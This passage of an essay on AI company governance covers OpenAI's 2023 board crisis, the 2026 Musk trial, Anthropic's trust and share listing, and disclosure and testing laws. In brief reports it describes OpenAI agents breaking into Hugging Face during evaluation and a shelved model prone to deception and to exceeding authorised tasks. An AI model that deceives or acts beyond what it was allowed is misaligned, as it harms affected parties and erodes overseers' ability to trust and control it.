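Money doesn't fully explain the employees' letter. The directors had given staff almost no evidence, and Sutskever recalls that when executives warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever himself eventually signed the letter, and testified that he did so to save the company and wasn't worried about his shares.

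The board agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. In 2017 Musk had told his co-founders that their ability to leave was their greatest power. Sutskever and Brockman disagreed, because they thought a company close to AGI would matter more than any individual. Six years later the employees' threat to leave proved decisive, but they used it to protect their chief executive.

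### What the 2026 trial added

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, alleging that they had betrayed the non-profit's mission, and his lawyers devoted much of the trial in spring 2026 to Altman's honesty. In a recorded deposition, Toner said the board had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's candour and his resistance to oversight (CBS News, *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk*, 2026). Swift (2026) reports that one former colleague described "a toxic culture of lying".

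Altman told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He attributed the dispute to misunderstandings and criticised how the board had handled his removal, adding, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit, but the suit concerned the use of a charity's assets, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had misled his directors.

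Most of the accusers had something to gain. Musk owns a competitor, Sutskever and Murati have founded their own AI companies, and Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned as chief executive. But their complaints were similar, and Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, so damaging its chief executive could have cost him money. The testimony is good evidence that several senior people who worked closely with Altman stopped trusting what he told them, but weaker evidence about particular alleged lies, many of which rest on one person's account.

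Just before the trial, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in The New Yorker headlined "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" (discussed in Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, 2026). The article draws on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, who now runs a rival. Some directors concluded from the memos that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

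That is a severe standard for a chief executive, but OpenAI invites it by describing its technology as something that could transform or endanger humanity. The allegations mostly concern how Altman treated directors and colleagues. They don't show that he has concealed a dangerous model, but they are a reason to verify what he says about a model's dangers. Altman endorsed part of the case for verification when he testified that no one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are".

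### Founders whom nobody can dismiss

He was talking about Musk, who now has at SpaceX much of the control he wanted at OpenAI. SpaceX has owned xAI, Musk's AI company, since February 2026. Before that merger, Musk held about 42% of SpaceX's equity and 79% of its votes, according to filings with the US communications regulator. Mark Zuckerberg similarly owns roughly 13% of Meta but casts about 60% of the votes, because his class of shares carries ten votes per share.

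Such shares let a founder control a company with a small stake. If a founder owns a fraction f of the company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder has a majority when 10f is greater than 1 − f, which is true of any stake above one-eleventh, or just over 9%. The founder can therefore sell nine-tenths of the company and still choose every director. In 2019 about two-thirds of the votes cast by Meta's outside shareholders favoured an independent chair, but the proposal failed.

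There is a safety argument for founder control. Zuckerberg could shelve a profitable model that worried him, and investors couldn't replace him for it, though he could also release a model despite everyone else's concerns. Founder control gives one person's judgement more effect, whether that judgement is good or bad. Anyone who thinks AI's stakes are extreme and doesn't want to rely on virtue should therefore find it harder to accept than OpenAI's arrangement. People who expect modest effects can treat it as a deal that investors knew about when they bought the shares.

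Altman, by contrast, had no votes to protect him in 2023, and the board could lawfully dismiss him at any time. He survived because employees and investors wanted him. A rule against shares that carry ten votes each would constrain Zuckerberg and Musk but would have made no difference to Altman.

### Vetting and personal liability

British regulators approve senior bankers before they are appointed, judging them on honesty and reputation, competence, and financial soundness. A similar test for the leaders of AI companies would be most useful after they were appointed. In 2023 OpenAI's directors had serious allegations and no established way to check them. A regulator with the power to demand documents and interview Murati's colleagues could have found out which allegations were true before anyone lost a job.

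Jes Staley's career at Barclays shows how this works in practice. Regulators vetted and approved him before he became chief executive in 2015. In 2018 they fined him about £640,000 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower, but let him stay. The following year he approved a misleading letter to the FCA about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He left the bank in 2021, after the regulators shared their preliminary findings, and in 2025 a tribunal upheld his ban from senior posts in the industry.

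Vetting had predicted none of this. Enforcing the duty to be truthful with a regulator did eventually end his banking career, but it took about six years from the letter to the tribunal's ruling. That would be far too slow on Kokotajlo's timetable, so a regulator of AI executives would need the power to suspend them while it investigated. Letting executives appeal to a court within days would make it harder for a government to abuse that power.

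Personal liability is easier to justify. British banks must state in writing which senior manager is responsible for each part of the business. If the bank breaks a rule there, the regulator can punish the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An AI developer could likewise name the person responsible for testing, for security and for the internal use of new models. An investigator would then have known whom to question after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives would also face the threat of a ban or a fine even if their company couldn't pay damages. As with a negligence rule, it is hard to know what counts as reasonable, and AI developers don't have the decades of practice that bankers can compare themselves with.

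### Financial interests and whistleblowers

Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer challenged Altman at the trial for not mentioning an indirect interest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) lists companies that deal with OpenAI and in which Altman has a stake, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. A ban on owning shares in one's own company would not cover these three stakes. US law forbids most federal officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances. An AI developer could apply that rule to its executives with little burden, even if AI turns out to be an ordinary product. OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy in 2024, but a policy that the board can waive is weaker than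 a law.

Limits on executives wouldn't have changed the outcome in 2023, when the larger financial interest belonged to the staff. A more useful measure would keep share sales from depending on whether the chief executive stayed, for example by having buyers pay into an account that they couldn't withdraw from if he left. Buyers would want a lower price in return. Employees would then have had one fewer reason to demand Altman's return, though they could still have believed that the board was wrecking the company.

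Whistleblower protection addresses an earlier stage, when somebody knows of a problem and is afraid to report it. Even Sutskever, a co-founder and director, resorted to disappearing emails, and ordinary staff had more to fear. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise not to criticise the company. Altman apologised for this term and withdrew it, and OpenAI has since set up an anonymous hotline. Complaints about a chief executive also need a route to someone he doesn't employ, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. These protections impose little burden and would be worth having under any of the three forecasts. But someone must still investigate the resulting allegations properly, which nobody did in 2023.

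### Dismissal powers that survive pressure

Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard professor who studies corporate governance, concludes from the affair that a company serious about its social purpose has to constrain both investors and executives. He also thinks directors need more than independence. They need a positive incentive to pursue the social goal, and perhaps outside scrutiny of their decisions (summarised in Board Agenda). OpenAI's directors were independent of investors, but they had no successor the staff would accept and were not ready to publish any evidence.

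OpenAI's board could have suspended Altman on full pay, appointed an outside investigator and promised a decision within a month. Suspension is easier to defend than dismissal when the evidence is second-hand, and employees are less likely to resign over something that may be reversed in four weeks. A suspension would also have given Altman the hearing that WilmerHale found he never had. The drawback, which Sutskever feared, is that a skilful executive would use the month to win the directors over.

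McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that governments appoint one or a few directors, or non-voting observers, to the boards of AI developers, but they oppose giving the state a majority. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft and the staff did not take the directors' word that they had a serious case. An observer who had seen the evidence could have told them whether the directors did. But a government official on the board might also tell the other members what the government wants and share the company's confidential information with the government.

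No law can force 700 people to keep working for a board they despise, and it would be unwise to try. Their revolt protected an executive whom several colleagues considered dishonest, but it also checked four inexperienced and poorly prepared directors. Giving the board a power of dismissal that nobody could resist would have made the directors' inexperience and poor preparation more dangerous.

OpenAI's directors still have the legal power to dismiss Altman. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, argues in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that the 2023 board achieved the opposite of what it wanted, since Altman stayed while the directors and many of the researchers most concerned about safety left. Fried doubts that the present directors will do anything drastic soon. Altman helped choose them, and at the trial the jury saw text messages in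 which he and Nadella discussed the candidates.

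## Companies bound by a mission

OpenAI's directors were able to dismiss Altman because the founders had put a charity in charge of the company. The founders expected AI to transform society and did not want investors to have final control when it did. Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, shared that forecast and gave a trust the power to choose most of the company's directors. Both companies ask investors for billions of dollars, but people the investors did not choose decide how much profit to give up.

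### OpenAI's charity and the cap on profits

A nonprofit has no shareholders, so it can't raise money by selling shares. In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but that the nonprofit's board controlled. Its announcement, *OpenAI LP*, said that the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and that the limit for later investors would probably be lower. Any profit above the limits would belong to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

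OpenAI justified the cap by forecasting that, if it built AGI, it would create far more wealth than it would owe to its investors and staff. It wanted the surplus to go to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If AI became an ordinary software business and the stake grew to $200 million, the cap would never apply. If the stake would otherwise have reached $50 billion, $49 billion would go to the nonprofit. An investor who expected AI to have modest effects therefore would not have expected the cap to reduce their return.

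The cap did little to restrain the company before returns reached it. An investor whose stake has grown tenfold wants it to grow tenfold again, whether or not returns are capped at 100 times the investment. The nonprofit's board, which controlled the company, was supposed to restrain it.

In May 2025 Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong competitors. OpenAI also needed money. The Japanese investor SoftBank had agreed that spring to lead a $40 billion investment, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

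### The conversion of October 2025

OpenAI could not simply drop the charity, because state attorneys general supervise charities. Those of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both reviewed its plans. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of charity law, told Stokel-Walker (2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*) that under earlier proposals the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants, with little real control over the business. In October 2025, both attorneys general accepted a version that turned the business into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no caps on returns. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove every director.

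The charity exchanged its right to the surplus above the caps for a fixed stake, which changed what it gains under each forecast. Suppose the caps had limited investors and staff to a hypothetical total of $500 billion.

| Value of the company | Charity's share with caps | Charity's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $600 billion | $100 billion | $156 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
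| $10 trillion | $9.5 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the charity gains from the conversion if the company is worth less than about $676 billion and loses if it is worth more. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would narrow the gap in the bottom row. Even so, the conversion gave up part of the charity's claim in the future the founders designed the cap for.

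The foundation kept more of its control over OpenAI than of its financial stake. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced conditions that require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide questions of safety and security, instead of balancing it against shareholders' returns as a public benefit corporation usually must. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of major changes to its governance. A public official can therefore act if OpenAI breaks its promises, whereas in an ordinary public benefit corporation only large shareholders can sue.

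The foundation's directors may not want to use these powers. Gioino reported in June that nearly all of them also sit on the company's board. Aprill thinks that for directors in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two directors now serve only on the foundation's board: Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who joined in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

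The committee also enters the process late. An internal group assesses each model's risks, and then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision, but it has to learn of the problem first. In November 2022, OpenAI's directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

Critics also noticed that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring. Fried told Gioino that this matters little, since the attorneys general still require the foundation to attend to safety. He is more worried about changes OpenAI might seek before its expected share offering. He also thinks the foundation's directors are no more constrained than their predecessors were in 2023.

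### What the verdict against Musk decided

Musk separately sued to hold OpenAI to its original purpose. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, which removed the most immediate legal threat to the new structure.

The jury's verdict did not endorse that structure. A defendant can win because the plaintiff had no right to sue, waited too long or failed to prove his facts, and none of these would mean the charity got a fair price for giving up the caps. The jury also didn't have to predict whether the foundation's directors would ever stop a profitable release. The attorneys general, who normally enforce a charity's purpose, had already made their own agreement with OpenAI. Its conditions did not depend on the outcome of this lawsuit, which was brought by a donor who now owns a competitor.

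### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic had more freedom than OpenAI, because it began as a company and could choose any structure its investors would accept. It explained its choice in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) by pointing to externalities, the harms and benefits to people outside the company. The larger these are, the less Anthropic expects ordinary corporate governance to serve those people, and it thought AI might create larger externalities than any earlier technology. Becoming a public benefit corporation didn't change who could elect and remove the directors, so Anthropic created a shareholder with different interests.

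The Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a single Class T share, which pays nothing and elects a majority of the board. The trust can have up to five trustees, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company. Its power grew in stages. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it could at first choose one director out of five. Since February 2026 it has had the right to choose four out of seven. Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of everyday business and focus on extreme events, for example by making sure the company's leaders test future models for catastrophic risks before rushing to release them.

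Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who have since chosen their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that the four trustees in October 2026 were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security analyst; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Christiano, who now sits on OpenAI's foundation, was one of the original five trustees. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

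A trust can also lose its board majority by leaving a seat empty. A director chosen by Anthropic's trust resigned in May 2026, and the trust had not replaced him by early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by the shareholders. The shareholders' directors included the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The charter in force at the time let the chief executive break ties, so Dario Amodei would have won if the board had split along those lines. The trustees could have prevented this at any time by filling the seat.

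### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic called the trust an experiment and wanted a way to correct it. Morley and colleagues describe three ways to change its powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the shareholders or, until the trust gained its board majority, with the directors. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change or abolish the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise over time, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections and to face higher stakes.

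For years outsiders couldn't tell how strong this last provision was. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the possibility that a few large investors could override the trustees whenever they liked. In October 2026, loops examined the company's charter and found no such override. This suggested that the rule was in the trust's agreement, which Anthropic had not published. Only the company and shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough can enforce that agreement.

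Anthropic changed the balance again when it listed its shares. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the US securities regulator that October, describes another special share, Class F, created for a company owned by the seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues, so its votes determine who fills the three seats that the trust doesn't. Lichtenberg notes that if the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders in the arrangement.

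Anthropic's employees received Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the people whose work the trustees are supposed to check are a greater threat to the trustees' authority than outside investors are. Anthropic's staff may have a formal vote, which OpenAI's staff lacked when most of them sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023.

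Anthropic's founders have less control than Zuckerberg has at Meta, because they can elect only three directors while he can elect all of them. But it isn't clear who at Anthropic decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such a question to go to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

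### The precedent of Ben & Jerry's

Two Harvard lawyers, Fried and Reiter (2026), give the most thorough criticism of both structures in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*. They call people "guardians" if they can override investors for the sake of a mission and choose their own successors. They know of only three companies, the first of them the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that have given guardians power over a mission sharply at odds with investors' interests.

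| | Ben & Jerry's | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardians | Independent directors | Directors of the nonprofit | Trustees |
| Power | Social mission and brand | Choose the whole board | Choose four of seven directors |
| Can shareholders remove them? | No | No | Yes, with a large majority |

Other companies with a mission avoid the conflict. Bosch and Patagonia belong to organizations with a social purpose and have no outside investors. Hershey and the drug maker Novo Nordisk have outside investors, but the foundation or trust that controls each company wants much the same thing as the investors do.

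Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed to leave its social mission to a board of independent directors. For two decades the two sides settled their disputes in private. In July 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts of Unilever followed, several US states sold its securities, and the two sides went to court. The next year Unilever enabled the Israeli company to keep selling the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls. The board's decision had the opposite of its intended effect and was very expensive for Unilever. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business.

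The losses are hard to measure. Gioino reports that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion in the months after the announcement. Some of that fall had other causes, since Unilever also made an unpopular and unsuccessful £50 billion bid for a division of the drug maker GSK in that period. The reversal over Israel is firmer evidence than the fall in market value.

Fried and Reiter attribute the problem to the guardians' incentives. Ordinary directors can lose their jobs for wasting money, and owning shares in the company gives them a reason not to waste it. Neither applies to guardians. Nobody can write a bonus contract for benefiting humanity, because people disagree about what counts as a benefit and can't measure it. Guardians are "agents without principals" who answer only to one another.

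Most critics conclude that guardians will do too little because they will give way to investors whose money the company needs, founders it can't replace, and employees whose wealth is in its shares. Fried and Reiter accept this but think guardians may also do too much, which could hurt both the investors and the mission. They call this "double trouble" and count Altman's dismissal as an example of guardians doing too much, since it backfired and nearly destroyed OpenAI.

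OpenAI fits the theory less well than Ben & Jerry's does. WilmerHale found that worries about safety had not caused the dismissal, so the directors probably weren't pursuing the mission too zealously. The directors investigated poorly, but directors chosen by investors can do that too. It is also unknown how safe OpenAI would be if the board had not acted.

Fried and Reiter call Anthropic's provision for overriding its trustees a "kill switch". They argue that it protects investors even if nobody uses it, because trustees who know they can lose their powers won't push too far. The provision also makes the trustees more likely to do too little. Fried told Gioino that having to win over the trust or its directors could still "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business.

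How much harm shareholders could do by overruling the trustees depends on the forecast. If AI's effects are modest, the public loses little when the trust backs down. If AI is about to transform society, the trustees matter most when they want to stop something enormously profitable, which is also when a large majority of shareholders would have the strongest reason to remove them. Anthropic anticipated this by raising the required majority over time, but any such threshold applies equally to shareholders who are protecting their money and shareholders who are correcting a foolish trustee.

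Fried and Reiter expect few companies to choose guardians whom investors can't remove. Gioino points out that Sutskever and Murati both left OpenAI to found companies without guardians. Fried and Reiter conclude that regulators shouldn't count on such arrangements spreading voluntarily, and that guardians at one or two companies will achieve little, because an unguarded rival will take any profitable opportunity that a guarded company gives up. They don't say whether OpenAI would be better without its foundation. The theory rests on three companies, one of which hasn't yet faced a crisis. Fried also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes.

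### Why company design may not be enough

Tallarita is among those who expect guardians to do too little. After Altman's return in 2023, Tallarita wrote that "[e]ven creative governance structures will struggle to tame the profit motive", because AI companies need so much cash. A company raising $40 billion has to offer terms that large investors will accept, and SoftBank's terms included a change to the company's structure.

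He had these doubts before the AI boom. In *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (2020), he and his Harvard colleague Lucian Bebchuk examined chief executives' promises to run their companies for the benefit of workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. They argued that directors have little incentive to keep such promises, since investors appoint directors and directors' pay often depends on the share price. They also thought the promises could do harm by persuading the public and legislators that outside rules were unnecessary.

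A trust with no financial interest in the company addresses the point about directors' pay and appointment, but not the point about legislation. A trust can bind only one company, while a law can make every developer test a model before release, so that none loses customers by testing. Company design therefore can't replace public rules, though it might help a company obey them willingly or fill gaps until those rules exist. Anthropic presents the trust partly as a response to laws that haven't yet caught up with AI.

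### Evidence that a mission can change decisions

Defenders of these structures reply that safety and profit conflict less often than critics assume. Anthropic says it needs commercial success to do safety research on the most advanced models and to set an example that competitors will follow. It has also published a report on its progress, the *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), with a commentary by the trust, and plans to publish one every year. Delaware law requires it to report only to shareholders, and only every two years.

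Some decisions did cost the companies money. In a letter accompanying the prospectus, Anthropic's founders promised to keep advertising out of its chatbot, Claude, because a company that depends on advertising wants users to spend as much time as possible with the product. They also reserved the right to move more slowly than competitors for the sake of safety, citing a model they had at first withheld from wide release because it was too good at hacking (Vonk, 2026, *Anthropic goes public*).

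In a similar case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report of 28 September 2026. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety work, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more prone to deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November.

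These cases refute the strongest form of the criticism, that a company under commercial pressure will release whatever it has. They are weaker evidence that the governance structures work. At OpenAI the chief executive or his delegate makes the release decision, so the delay is better evidence of its managers' caution than of its foundation's power. A deceptive model is also a bad product, so even a company with no mission might have held it back. A more direct test would be a case in which the guardians stopped managers who wanted to release a profitable model, but neither company has reported one.

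Anthropic's message to investors was also more cautious than its message to the public. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of Amodei's proposals for slowing down only if the whole industry does. He also reports that Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A trustee who concluded that recursive self-improvement was too dangerous would therefore have to oppose the strategy that investors had just funded.

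### What public shareholders change

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), for a total of about $94 billion, in a sale that closed the next day. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip maker NVIDIA, bought another $26 billion of shares that carry no ordinary votes. The first public trade was at $111.50, 34% above the offer price (Constantin, 2026), but the price had fallen to $88.91 by the end of the second day.

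The new shareholders have almost no formal power. The ordinary Class A shares can never hold more than 49.9% of the general vote, and the prospectus warns that their owners generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, which own about 14.6% and 13.4% of the company, have no general vote. Vonk observes that Anthropic has deliberately removed shareholder oversight, which leaves governments as the main outside check on seven founders and five trustees.

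Investors can still influence a company by refusing to give it more money. Zinner (2026) reports in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The share sales brought in about $117 billion after costs, which covers the first year but only about 13% of the total. The rest must come from customers, lenders or further sales of shares. Revenue in the third quarter was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. A trust that delayed an important model for a year would have to explain how the company would pay its bills. Some of the largest bills come from suppliers that are also shareholders and whose contracts give them rights beyond those attached to their shares.

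The share price may matter as much inside the company. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees had to guess what would happen to the sale of their shares. Anthropic's employees can check the price daily, and if Mowshowitz is right, they also hold some of the power to overrule the trust. The founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity weakens their financial motive, but it doesn't bind the staff.

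Listing also makes it easier to hold the directors to their mission in court. Shareholders need a 2% stake to sue an unlisted public benefit corporation, which would have been $30 billion of stock at the roughly $1.5 trillion valuation implied by the offer price. Now that Anthropic is listed, they need $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. A charity or a wealthy critic could afford that, but so could an investor who thinks Anthropic is too cautious. Any of them would have to get past the safe harbour in Delaware law. Anthropic must also publish quarterly accounts and disclose its main risks. The first risk in its prospectus is that its models have acted in unintended or misaligned ways and may do so again.

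OpenAI's own share offering was still only expected in June 2026, when Gioino wrote about it. It would test the October 2025 agreement more severely than Anthropic's sale tested the trust, because OpenAI's investors have no kill switch and the foundation can replace the whole board. Fried told her he wouldn't be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the agreement if those terms made it hard to sell shares at a reasonable price. The two elected state officials would then have to decide how much control the foundation should keep.

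## Binding public oversight of private developers

State attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promises because it began as a charity, but they have no such power over Google, Meta or xAI. Supporters of binding oversight want one law for every AI developer. The companies would stay private and choose their own leaders, as airlines and drug makers do, but outsiders could inspect their work and stop it. The chief executive's character and the board's structure would then matter less, because outsiders could block a dangerous model even if the company wanted to proceed.

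Dario Amodei published a version of this proposal three times in 2026, and it became stricter each time. In 2025 he wanted developers to disclose what they were doing. In June 2026 he wanted the government to be able to block a release, and by November he wanted it to be able to stop a training run. His forecast shortened over the same period, but he was also reacting to events, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the discovery that Anthropic's Mythos model was very good at hacking. Someone who rejects his forecast could still accept the parts of his proposal that respond to those events.

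### Disclosure laws

Anthropic supported three state disclosure laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and, in early 2026, Illinois's SB 315. Amodei writes that evidence gathered through such laws could later help legislators target the most serious risks precisely.

California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, including those from models they use only internally. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

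The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", and requires the developer to test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents. Developers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
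|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
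| Power to take a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

Anthropic's recent revenue of $68 billion a year is about $1 million every eight minutes. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $2 billion. The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which makes it the clearest example of an outside body with legal power to overrule a developer. But its authority depends on the developer offering the model in Europe, so a developer that trains a model in the United States and uses it only for its own research is largely out of reach.

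### What the safety frameworks promise

California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, so the law is only as strict as the framework. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study for the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework didn't mention the practice, to 100%, if it met the highest possible standard. Saying that the company "may consider" a practice earned less than promising to do it.

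The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for reducing them and 49% for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Its overall score of 34% was the highest of the twelve.

| | Overall | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
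| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Median of all twelve | 18% | 20% |
| Best score on each criterion, combined | 54% | 75% |

The bottom row shows that a company could score three times the median by copying its competitors' best practice on every point. The gap is widest in governance, where other industries already offer models to copy. Seven of the twelve frameworks gave internal auditors no role. Most were also unclear about who makes the final decision or has a veto.

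The scores measure documents, so they will underrate careful companies that publish little and overrate careless ones that promise a lot. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the evaluation results its framework had promised. The grading also involves judgement. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind the same 20% but gave Meta only 5%, because it looked at more than the frameworks. SaferAI had helped write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which it ranked third. The scores are also out of date, since Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026.

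Even so, the study shows a weakness in disclosure laws. Stelling and colleagues found that vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. They also note that it remains legally unclear what would violate SB 53. Unless the law sets minimum standards for commitments, a company that fears a fine has a reason to make them vaguer.

### Testing models like aircraft

In June 2026 Amodei argued that the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules. He wanted rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before an airline can carry passengers in it. The most capable AI models would have to pass a similar check before being released to the public.

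Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model, or reverse its release, if the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. It couldn't do so for any other reason, such as a chatbot's political opinions. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

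Amodei left open whether a government agency would do the testing, or private organisations that the government licensed and inspected. Private organisations might find it easier to hire experts, but if developers chose and paid the testers, strict ones could lose business to lenient ones. The FAA's own record illustrates the danger, since it let Boeing do much of the checking of the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

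The federal government had taken a smaller step a few days earlier. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) explains that Trump's executive order of 2 June lets the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which systems count as "covered frontier models" and sets up a government review of them before release, which is voluntary for developers. If the reviewers find a flaw, the developer can fix it before release, but the order doesn't let the government forbid the release. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted to make such testing mandatory.

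The review is also hard for outsiders to judge, because the administration kept its procedures confidential. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish them. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed report on a model's hacking capabilities could help criminals. But the public can't tell whether reviewers are lenient or treat companies equally without knowing their standards.

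A model can do damage while its developer is still testing it, unlike an aircraft, which can't harm passengers until they board. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal training and evaluation, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September Amodei proposed that every leading developer accept a permanent team of embedded evaluators from organisations such as the testing group METR, with the same access as an employee. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both how it trained its models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors and has since begun working with such evaluators. OpenAI promised to do the same.

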